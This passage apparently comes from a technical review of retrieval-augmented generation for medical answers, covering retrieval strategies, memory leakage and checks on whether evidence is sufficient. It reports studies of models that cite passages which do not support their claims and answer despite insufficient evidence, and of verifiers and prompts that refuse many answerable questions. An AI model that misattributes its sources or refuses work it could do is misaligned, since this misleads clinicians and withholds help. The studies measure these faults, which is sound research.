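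Plain vector search was the baseline. The hybrid strategy merged its results with those of BM25 using weighted rank fusion, and the reranking strategy applied a cross-encoder to the top 30 vector results. Multi-query search had the model rephrase the question three ways and favoured chunks retrieved by more than one version. The last strategy used MMR to choose varied chunks from 40 candidates.

| Strategy | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness | Relevancy | Mean of the four |
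|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| Hybrid | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 | 0.820 |
| Reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 | 0.827 |
| Multi-query | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| MMR | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 | 0.787 |
| No retrieval | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 | 0.316 |

Precision here is the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, and recall is how much of the necessary information the retrieved chunks contain. Faithfulness measures whether the chunks support the answer's claims, and relevancy measures how directly the answer addresses the question. GPT-4o-mini generated both the answers and all four scores, so the scores may be biased towards its own style.

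Two differences between the strategies are large enough to matter. Multi-query search had much lower precision than any other strategy, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.630 to 0.709, against 0.766 to 0.846 for vector search. The rephrasings apparently brought in chunks that were on topic but didn't answer the question. MMR had considerably lower recall than vector search (0.728 to 0.813 against 0.856 to 0.921), presumably because some of the similar chunks it skipped contained necessary details.

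Reranking came first overall, but by only 0.005, and its interval for precision overlaps with that of vector search. The gain in precision may still be real. Comparing the strategies question by question could detect a smaller difference, but Bal and Puhan don't report doing this. The differences in faithfulness are too small to mean anything.

The order could easily change on a larger collection. Reranking slightly lowered recall here but raised it for Venkatesh and colleagues, who had over 20 times as many passages, a longer shortlist and a reranker built for biomedical text. PubMed is far larger than either collection.

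All of the strategies used the same prompt, which instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided document excerpts", to cite the numbered excerpts for each claim, and to write "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the excerpts fell short. Bal and Puhan credit this prompt for the high faithfulness scores. They may be right, but they didn't test any other prompt, so their experiment can't show it.

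The bottom row of the table is also easy to misread. The model scored highest on faithfulness when it had no sources, because there was nothing for its answers to contradict. Its low relevancy score without retrieval is also not a reliable measure of how well it could answer from its training alone if the prompt still restricted it to the excerpts.

### How parametric memory gets into the answer

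Retrieval selects the text added to the model's prompt, but the model predicts each word of the answer from both the prompt and its parameters. No step in that calculation excludes facts the model learned in training.

When no passages are supplied, an instruction to use only supplied passages mostly stops models from answering from memory. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models answered general questions with no facts supplied. Their score on F1, a measure of how well an answer matches the correct one, was 0.299 under a permissive prompt and 0.035 under a strict one.

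A medical search usually returns something related, even if it doesn't answer the question, which makes the instruction to answer only from retrieved text harder to follow. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* describes models that received excerpts from treatment guidelines. When the excerpts didn't cover the question, the models sometimes declined to answer. In other cases they noted the gap and then answered from general medical knowledge, so the reader could at least tell that the answer didn't come from the excerpts.

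Readers often can't tell whether a model took an answer from the retrieved passages or from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a way to detect hidden use of memory. When an answer contained a value, typically a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages, they replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that used the passages would report the false value instead of repeating the original from memory.

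Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, perhaps because larger models remember more. The rate also depended on how far off the false date was. For the largest model in that family, the rate was 8.5% for dates off by two to five years and 17.6% for dates off by more than a century. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still had a citation, even though the cited passage now gave a different date.

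These were small models answering general-knowledge questions, so the percentages may not apply to current systems or to medicine. The method also covers only cases in which the passages contain an answer. Leakage could be more common when they don't, because the passages then offer no alternative to what the model learned in training. For example, a model might add a drug's usual dose from its training data to a summary whose sources don't include it.

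A citation isn't a record of where a claim came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then repeated the question. On three sets of Wikipedia questions, the model switched its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims, although the passage it had originally cited was still in the prompt. In one case, the model cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode for a correct statement about the actor Heath Ledger.

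Memory can also make search look more useful than it is. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that models have already memorized many of the facts covered by tests of search agents, so an agent can do well by looking up an answer it already has. The same could be true of BioASQ, whose questions draw on published papers that may be in a model's training data.

Developers can't switch parametric memory off. The model needs the same parameters to read the passages, such as to recognize that "MI" in a cardiology abstract means myocardial infarction.

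## Does retrieval make medical answers more accurate?

Retrieval sometimes makes medical answers more accurate. It helps most when the model can't answer correctly on its own and the document collection contains the answer. If the model can already answer correctly without retrieval, or the search returns only loosely related passages, accuracy often stays the same and can fall.

### Expert ratings of each stage

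*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B with and without retrieval on 200 questions. Half were real questions from patients, and half were case-based questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The search covered PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls (a collection of clinical review articles), and returned 16 passages per question. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

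The experts rated the passages against a list of 1,925 statements that good answers had to include. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements for its question. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. All 16 passages together covered 33% of the statements. The search did worse on exam-style cases (15% relevant) than on patients' questions (28%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to the many details of history and symptoms in each case.

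Both models then missed many of the relevant passages and cited more irrelevant ones:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages cited per answer, of about 3.5 available | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant passages cited per answer | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Change in that share with retrieval | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
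| Change in the share of statements that were correct | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in the share of essential statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

The largest drop in factuality, 6 points, is a net change of only 12 answers out of 200. Experts who rated the same statement agreed only moderately on whether it was correct. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that retrieval does harm, but better evidence that this kind of retrieval doesn't help.

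Several errors came from retrieved passages that didn't quite match the question. GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal when retrieval supplied an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the question. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models used with retrieval described the flu season instead of the illness. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, retrieval returned material about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy, and Llama answered about her.

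### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues also tested two remedies. They trained a filter on the experts' ratings to remove irrelevant passages, and they had the model draft an answer to use as the search query. On one set of exam questions, the filter classified 32% of the passages retrieved with these drafts as relevant, compared with 13% for the original queries.

With both remedies, Llama-3.1-8B scored up to 12.0 points higher than without retrieval on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and 8.2 points higher on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets. It gained nothing on three others, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

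These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages. Much of the largest gain, Llama's 12.0 points on MedMCQA, came from ordinary retrieval, which added 9.2 points with 32 passages and no remedies. The remedies contributed far more on MedQA, a set of US licensing questions. Ordinary retrieval with 32 passages lowered Llama's score there from 67.2% to 63.6%, and the two remedies together raised it to 74.0%.

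All five question sets were multiple choice, so the gains don't show that filtering and rewriting would also reverse the drop in factuality that the experts found in full written answers.

### Two exams on which retrieval helped

*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions of the kind cardiologists use to prepare for certification. Retrieval covered 123 guideline and textbook documents. All 14 scored higher with retrieval, nine of them by a statistically significant margin.

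| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 57.5% |

The weakest models gained the most from retrieval, and DeepSeek R1, which was already the best, gained the least. Llama's gain overstates how much the documents' content helped, because without retrieval the model tended to choose option A whatever the question, and adding passages to the prompt happened to correct this.

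GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are also the two models that Kim and colleagues tested. On their full set of licensing-style questions, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy slightly, from 71.1% to 70.5%, and Llama's from 49.4% to 45.8%. The choice of model therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the collections they searched. Tarabanis and colleagues used 123 documents on the exam's subject, while Kim and colleagues used tens of millions of passages on subjects from histology to comic books. The cardiology system also had each model rewrite the question before searching, which is similar to one of Kim and colleagues' remedies.

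The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) includes a smaller test of the same kind. Retrieval raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52.15% to 65.57% on 488 questions from the Swedish exam for doctors. Moëll and colleagues advise caution about this result because they built the benchmark, so they knew what kinds of questions it contained and could add documents "tailored to answer those questions". They conclude only that added context can help with specific questions, not that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe to use.

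Gemini's low starting score is another reason for caution. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 85% on this exam without retrieval. The benchmark also marks an answer wrong if the model leaves out the option's letter, so part of Gemini's improvement could have come from better formatting.

### Results on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full expert evaluation on models from 2026, but several teams have compared newer models with and without outside sources. Their results also differ widely.

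*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that patients and relatives had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. On the 40 questions whose marking schemes called for references, GPT-5 scored 73.8% without web search and 72.8% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.8% without it and 63.9% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and 40 questions are too few to rule out a modest gain or loss. Zhao and colleagues found that retrieved material could "crowd out" a model's existing knowledge. On a question about clinical trials, one model explained the trial phases correctly without search but left them out with it.

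*WildSEEK* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, likewise reports that search did not meaningfully improve the factuality of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Other tests found large gains. For *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues wrote 639 questions from published reports of unusual cases that standard guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to about 82% with retrieved case reports. However, the collection of 53,617 reports included the one each question was based on, and a doctor with a truly new case would have no such report to retrieve.

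*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian rules about subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination and similar matters. These rules change often and differ from those in other countries, so a model answering from memory can easily give an outdated or foreign one. In the main comparison, models gave 765 wrong answers from memory, and supplying the exact clause that governed the question corrected 684 of them. This is equivalent to perfect retrieval, since no system had to find the clause. But live web search also helped all ten models tested with it, raising their scores from between 51.5% and 82.2% to between 84% and 95%.

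The gains therefore depend on what the question asks for, even with recent models. A model usually remembers standard exam knowledge but is unlikely to remember a case report about one unusual patient or a recent change to a subsidy rule. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, so even perfect retrieval could add only about 4 points on that exam.

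### Retrieved evidence compared with trusted evidence

Even when a model lacks the answer, retrieval may search the wrong kind of source. Deka and Singh (2026) introduced a measure called Bio-GRACE to test this in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*. They used a dataset of 17,803 health claims from five sources, with 1,752 reserved for testing. Each claim comes with trusted reference evidence and a verdict of supported, contradicted or unaddressed.

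A small classifier estimates the probability of the correct verdict three times: from the claim alone (*C*), with abstracts retrieved from PubMed (*R*), and with the reference evidence (*G*). The score for a claim is the share of the possible benefit that retrieval delivers:

score = (*R* − *C*) / (*G* − *C*)

Suppose the classifier gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone and 0.8 with the reference evidence. Retrieved abstracts that raise this probability to 0.5 score 0.25, and abstracts that lower it to 0.2 score −0.5. Deka and Singh limit each score to the range from −1 to 1 and average the scores over the claims where the reference evidence helps.

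The average was negative for all three classifiers (−0.11, −0.15 and −0.20). Retrieval turned right verdicts into wrong ones at a rate of about 28%, and wrong verdicts into right ones at a rate of 14% to 16%. But the results differed widely between the five sources. The last two columns of the table below give macro-F1 scores for language models that returned only a verdict. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three verdicts equally.

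| Source of the claims | Test claims | Bio-GRACE score | Macro-F1, claim only | Macro-F1, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.676 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.435 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | 510 | −0.030 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 73 | −0.222 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | 974 | −0.378 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

PubMedQA and SciFact contain claims about scientific studies, which PubMed abstracts can settle. PUBHEALTH and HealthFC include public-health claims and misinformation, which may need news reports, official guidance or other material that PubMed doesn't hold. A search for a viral rumour about a vaccine can return sound vaccine abstracts that don't address the rumour.

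HealthFC doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its Bio-GRACE score is negative, yet the language models did much better on it with retrieval. The score describes the small classifiers, and larger models may get more out of an imperfect abstract. With only 73 claims, the difference could also be partly chance. Deka and Singh tested one search pipeline, using only PubMed, and caution against concluding from their results that retrieval fails in general.

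### Distracting passages

When retrieval fails, the problem may be the search or the way the model uses the passages. Deka and Singh's results point mostly to the search. Averaged over all five sources, the verdict-only language models scored 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence, so they could clearly use good evidence when they had it.

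Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, attribute more of the problem to the models. They tested five open models, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, on ten question sets. Retrieval usually changed the scores by only 1 or 2 points, and it lowered the smaller models' exam accuracy. Scores differed little whether the passages came from PubMed or from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site.

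They then chose 100 research questions that every search method had found enough information to answer. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% without retrieval to 66% with keyword search, but Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%. When the team mixed 20 unrelated documents into the results, Llama fell to 26% and Qwen to 25%, well below their scores without retrieval.

Twenty unrelated documents is a harsh test, and a good reranker would remove many of them. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Distraction was much rarer in the AusClinBench test, where newer models received one short clause, always the correct one. Across all 28 models, Epstein counted only 26 cases in which a model answered correctly from memory but wrongly with the clause.

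Newer models still make mistakes when they have good evidence. In the rare-case test, several of them answered some questions wrongly even when Lee and colleagues gave them the report that contained the answer. In over 40% of GPT-5.2's errors, the main fault was that it didn't do what the question asked. For example, it added treatments to the single step that the report recommended.

### Exam questions and literature questions

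Exam questions are a poor guide to how much retrieval helps an AI summary of research. They test settled knowledge that models have largely memorized, and a long case description makes a bad search query. Among question sets with written answers, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the largest gain on BioASQ's literature questions. Retrieving PubMed abstracts raised Llama-3.1-70B's score for overlap with the experts' wording from 21.9 to 29.0, while its scores on most of the other sets changed by less than a point. Some of that gain may come from reusing the abstracts' phrasing, since the score doesn't measure factual accuracy.

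Literature questions may also overstate the benefit of retrieval, because a single paper often contains the answer. In Deka and Singh's test, the search found the original source paper for 89.5% of the PubMedQA claims. An evidence synthesis, however, has to combine many studies, some of which disagree. The gains on literature questions are probably a better guide than the exam results to what a developer of a summary tool can expect, but they are likely still too high.

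### Constant or selective retrieval

Several of these teams recommend searching only when it is likely to help. Deka and Singh simulated this by using retrieval only for the sources with a positive Bio-GRACE score.

| System | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Retrieve for some sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, macro-F1 | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.567 |
| Verdict-only language models, macro-F1 | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.381 |

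The selective version did best in both rows, but it had an unfair advantage because its rule relied on knowing which dataset each claim came from, and Deka and Singh derived that rule from results on the same test. A deployed system would have to guess from the claim alone, so they present the simulation only as a reason to develop selective systems.

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that searches only when it detects a possible factual error in its own reasoning. A small model using this method scored higher on 600 MedQA questions than it did without retrieval, even though it skipped the search for 38.3% of them.

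Larger models may already be good at choosing when to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that models do better on the general prompts they choose to answer without searching than on those for which they search, and concludes that they are good at judging when search is unnecessary. But the prompts they answer without searching may be easier, and a model that is confident in outdated information about a drug may not search for the current label.

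Selective retrieval also conflicts with a grounding policy. If the system skips the search, it has no sources to cite, and the reader must rely on the model's memory. For summaries of medical research, it makes more sense to search every time and select which passages reach the model. The system can then check whether those passages are enough.

### Accuracy and traceability

An answer is accurate if it is right, and traceable if a reader can follow its claims to sources that support them. A model's answers can be accurate without being traceable. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or beat senior orthopaedic trainees on their 2024 exam, but one-third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. Many of its correct answers included such references.

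Retrieval can make answers easier to trace to their sources even when it doesn't make them more accurate. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, 89.8% of GPT-4o's references came from the retrieved passages, so a reader could open them. Llama-3.1-8B took only 62.2% of its references from the passages. It supplied the rest itself, and the team could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of those. Zhao and colleagues found that search improved citation accuracy for some models without raising their overall scores.

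Accuracy scores are bad at revealing when a model cites a real but irrelevant source. More than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were irrelevant to the question. Yet its statements were correct 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant passage and 97.1% when it cited a relevant one, presumably because it could state most of the facts correctly without the passages. A doctor who checked those citations would often find that the passage doesn't help confirm the statement, even though the statement is true.

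Models with search may cite a page without opening it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) finds that they often answer from only the short snippet in the search results. Its test questions include some about changes to US drug labels, where an outdated snippet could be dangerous.

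## How can a system tell whether it has enough evidence to answer?

A system can ask a model whether the retrieved passages contain an answer to the question. Good models usually judge this correctly for general-knowledge questions. Making a system act on the judgment is harder, because models often answer even when they have judged the passages insufficient. This check also doesn't detect when a complete answer comes from weak research.

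### Sufficient context, relevance and entailment

Most work on the problem starts from the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A context is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means roughly that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can run it before writing anything. A sufficient context can still be wrong, just as a fully supported claim can be false.

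Relevance is a looser test, because a passage can be about the right drug and disease without containing the information needed to answer the question. Entailment means that the text supports a particular answer, so a system can test for it only once it has an answer. This test is close to Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*, *s*" test. Suppose the question is how much drug X, the imaginary heart failure drug, cuts hospital admissions, and the model has drafted the answer "30%".

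| Retrieved passage | Relevant | Sufficient | Entails "30%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of how drug X acts on the heart | Yes | No | No |
| A trial with 20% fewer admissions on drug X | Yes | Yes | No |
| A trial with 30% fewer admissions on drug X | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the 20% trial, the system has enough evidence but the draft is wrong, so it should correct the draft instead of searching again.

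Joren and colleagues also count a context as insufficient if it is inconclusive or contradictory. This rule works for trivia, where a question has one answer, but less well for medicine. If three trials found fewer admissions on drug X and two found more, the check could block the summary, even though the reader needs to know that the trials disagree. A developer can avoid this by checking whether the passages are enough to report what trials have found, rather than to say whether the drug works.

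### Partial evidence

Passages can be on the right topic without containing enough evidence to answer the question. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) describe passages that leave out one part of the question, for example by covering admissions but not deaths, and passages that do not answer it at all. They also describe questions whose answer is spread over several passages. Checking each passage separately will find none of them sufficient, even if together they are.

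A passage can also narrow down the answer without settling it. For example, it might report a result for a whole class of drugs when the question is about one of them. *CLADE* (2026) tests how such passages lead models to guess when they would otherwise abstain.

When a question has several parts, the system needs to decide whether it has enough evidence for each one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that earlier tests score one answer per question, whereas a model may need to answer some parts and abstain on others. A research summary nearly always has several parts, so one verdict of "sufficient" for the whole summary is too coarse.

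### The accuracy of sufficiency raters

A sufficiency rater is a model that labels a context as sufficient or insufficient for answering a question. Joren and colleagues hand-labelled 115 examples from general-knowledge question sets to test some of these raters. They made the examples difficult by including contexts that mention the right names but lack the answer.

| Method | Needs the correct answer | Accuracy |
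|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions only | No | 87.0% |
| An entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Looking for the correct answer's words in the context | Yes | 80.9% |

With only 115 examples, a score of 93% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 96%. The entailment model did worse than Gemini, even though it had the correct answers, because it missed 27% of the sufficient contexts.

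The 93% probably overstates how well a rater would do on medical searches. None of the examples came from a medical question set, and the result depends heavily on how hard the insufficient cases are to recognize. Chen and colleagues show this with a crude method that counts how many of the question's words appear in the passage. It scored 0.993 at separating answerable questions from unrelated ones, where chance is 0.5. When people wrote the unanswerable questions about the passage itself, the score fell to 0.573. A PubMed search mostly returns papers on the topic, so a medical rater nearly always faces the harder kind of case.

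On six non-medical datasets with many such cases, Chen and colleagues measured how often a method rated a sufficient set of passages higher than an insufficient set for a matching example. When they simply asked a frontier model whether the passages were sufficient, it scored 0.784. Their own method scored 0.837 by combining three small programs, which check whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages suffice when read together. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question, which is fast enough to run after every search.

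Fact-checking systems have done much worse at recognising when evidence is insufficient or conflicting. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in one contest scored above 0.1 on claims with such evidence.

### Why models answer anyway

A model that abstains when it has no text to read may answer when given loosely related text. Joren and colleagues found this in models from 2024, which are now mostly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Part of the decline was desirable, since the retrieved text answered many of the questions. But all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the text was insufficient.

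Small open models still answer questions when the evidence is insufficient. Chen and colleagues told twelve of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient context also blocks many correct answers. In tests by Joren and colleagues, the better models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model had learned the whole answer in training, or had learned all but one fact, which the context supplied.

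### Combining confidence with sufficiency

Joren and colleagues therefore use a form of selective answering that combines the rater's label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. For open models, they estimate confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether the question's answer is correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

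A logistic regression then estimates the risk of a wrong answer:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficient))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the regression learns *a*, *b* and *c* from past answers. The system abstains if the risk is above a limit that the developer sets. A stricter limit gives fewer but more accurate answers.

The combined method raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with confidence alone. The largest gain was for Gemma 27B on one question set, at the strictest thresholds for answering. On another set, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, the sufficiency label had zero weight in the regression and there was no gain. The method used FLAMe, a rater that needs less compute, so a better rater might help more. FLAMe also labelled long contexts piece by piece, so it could miss an answer spread over two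 pieces.

This method doesn't quite suit a grounding policy because it is designed to produce correct answers from any source, so it will let through a confident answer from the model's memory. Under a grounding policy, an answer that the retrieved text doesn't contain should fail even if it is right, because the reader can't check it. Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to training models to abstain. Such training rewards a model for answering the questions it can answer from memory and abstaining on the rest, regardless of which passages are in the prompt.

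### What an imperfect check costs

In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 questions, and the search doesn't return sufficient context for 300 of them. A checker that judges whether the context is sufficient is wrong 7% of the time in each direction. It lets through 21 of the 300 questions that the system should not answer and blocks 49 of the 700 that it could have answered. The system answers 651 + 21 = 672 questions, an answer rate of 67.2%.

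Suppose also that the model is right 90% of the time with sufficient context and 40% of the time without it. With no checker, it gives 750 correct answers and 250 wrong ones. The checker reduces the wrong answers to about 78 and the correct ones to about 594, so accuracy among the answers given rises from 75% to 88%. Of the 156 correct answers it removes, 44 had sufficient context and 112 were guesses or came from memory. A developer of a grounded system should count only the 44 as a loss.

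Real checkers often make one type of error more than the other. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system for general questions, has a false-positive rate of 6.44% but labels 31.60% of sufficient cases insufficient. The next table applies these error rates, and those of Phi-4, to the same 1,000 questions. Phi-4 was one of the best of the twelve models that Chen and colleagues told to reply "unanswerable".

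| Checker | Let through, of 300 | Blocked, of 700 | Answer rate | Answers without sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 100% | 30.0% |
| Invented, wrong 7% each way | 21 | 49 | 67.2% | 3.1% |
| Judge in *S2G-RAG* | 19 | 221 | 49.8% | 3.9% |
| Phi-4 following an instruction | 120 | 128 | 69.2% | 17.3% |

The error rates come from different datasets, so the table allows only a rough comparison. Still, a separate judge appears to block unsupported answers much better than an instruction to the model that writes the answers. But the judge in *S2G-RAG* also refuses almost a third of the answerable questions, which may be acceptable if each refusal triggers another search.

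Repeated searching adds a risk, because each check is another chance for the system to decide wrongly that it can answer an unanswerable question. If each of three checks is wrong 7% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. That would be 59 of the 300 questions instead of 21, assuming that the errors are independent and the new searches find nothing useful. In practice, the figure would probably be lower, because the same model would judge similar passages each time and tend to repeat its verdict.

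### MedTrust-RAG: a statement that evidence is lacking

Several biomedical systems build a sufficiency check into the search itself. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, use two models, a verifier and a generator:

1. A keyword search and a vector search cover PubMed abstracts, StatPearls, textbooks and medical Wikipedia pages. The system merges the results and keeps the top 32 documents.
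2. The verifier tries to write a chain of reasoning in which every statement cites one of the documents.
3. If it can't, it writes a fixed statement beginning "Insufficient evidence was identified in the retrieved content", and describes what is missing.
4. The system adds that description to the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
5. Once the verifier succeeds, the generator answers from the verified reasoning.

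If all three rounds fail, the generator answers from parametric memory. The system therefore answers even though it has detected that its evidence is inadequate, which breaks the second rule of a grounding policy. This may be because Ning and colleagues tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions and counted only the correct option as a success, so an abstention would have scored the same as a wrong answer.

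The system averaged 64.1% on these sets with Llama-3.1-8B and 72.6% with Qwen3-8B, 2.7 and 2.4 points above the best alternative. Much of the gain came from training the verifier on about 17,000 good and bad examples, including unjustified refusals. Llama's scores fell by 2.3 to 4.3 points without this training and by 1.4 to 3.4 points without the repeated searches.

The verifier was still far too cautious after training. On the Indian entrance exam questions, the rate at which it declined despite sufficient evidence fell from 63.3% before training to 49.1% afterwards. These rates are approximate because an entailment model decided which evidence was sufficient. If they are roughly right, a version that actually abstained after three failed rounds could refuse many questions it had the evidence to answer.

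### PubMed Reasoner: reading in batches

*PubMed Reasoner* uses its sufficiency check to decide when to stop reading. After refining the query, it takes up to 20 top-ranked PubMed results and discards those whose titles and abstracts look irrelevant. It reads the rest five at a time and extracts passages that directly address the question. After each batch, a model judges whether the evidence so far contains "enough relevant and specific information to answer the question". If it does, the system writes the answer.

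On PubMedQA, about 65% of the questions passed the check within the first five articles and over 80% within ten. With GPT-4o, the system answered 78.32% correctly, compared with 75.20% for GPT-4o without retrieval and 73.28% for a system that searched once with an unrefined query.

It isn't clear how much the stopping rule contributed to accuracy. In an experiment without it, the Gemini version's accuracy fell from 77.26% to 67.20% when the model received the abstracts of all 20 papers, and to 64.12% when it received short summaries of them. But the experiment also replaced the extracted passages with more condensed text, which could explain the whole drop. Stopping early does save money. Together with better query planning, it cut the input text to less than half of what a comparable agent used, though this was still about 97 times as much as asking the model directly.

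This system doesn't abstain either. Its final prompt allows the model to "supplement your answer using your own knowledge" if the sources aren't enough. In the Gemini version, about 17% of the answers cited no finding that had passed the system's checks. In 54.1% of the GPT-4o version's errors, the search had returned no articles. One query joined nine terms with AND, including "Time Factors", and matched nothing. A program that counted the search results could have caught more than half of that version's wrong answers, although it would also have blocked any correct answers the model gave without articles.

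For an evidence synthesis, stopping after five papers is risky even when the check works. The five highest-ranked papers may report consistent findings while the sixth contradicts them, and the system could not detect this from the first five alone.

### A plain instruction

The simplest design is an instruction in the prompt. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested one on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The instruction was to list the present and missing evidence, judge whether the information was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. Each model answered 300 medical questions with this prompt and with an ordinary prompt. Many of the questions lacked patient details, such as a test result, so the experiment concerns missing patient information rather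 than missing literature.

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Sufficiency prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident answers that could be unsafe | 49.3% | 24.7% |
| Correct abstention | 32.8% | 66.9% |
| Asked for missing information | 10.6% | 63.8% |
| Identified the evidence that was removed | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| Potentially harmful treatment | 13.2% | 3.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the case was complete | 80.3% | 50.3% |

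The last row shows a large loss, but its size varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing, while Gemini gave the correct diagnosis 58 percentage points less often. A developer would have to retest the instruction on every model, and probably on every new version.

The models also rarely identified what was missing. With the sufficiency prompt, their responses included a request for more information in most cases but named the removed evidence in only about a fifth. This matters for systems such as MedTrust-RAG, which use the description of the gap to write the next query.

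In a smaller comparison, the section headings alone reduced the share of overconfident answers from 46.7% with the ordinary prompt to 37.7%, and adding an instruction to abstain reduced it to 22.9%. With the same headings and an instruction to commit to an answer, the share rose to 79.8%.

GPT-5.4-nano scored the answers, and its percentages are too high. Three clinicians reviewed a sample without knowing its verdicts. It had flagged every answer they considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. When Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring, the reduction in overconfident answers was 13.1 points, about half the reduction found with GPT-5.4-nano. The prompt seems to make models more careful, but the exact figures are unreliable.

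An explicit instruction to abstain may also fail when the search returns misleading text. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a study of small models in which such an instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when the evidence was misleading, and reports a result consistent with this.

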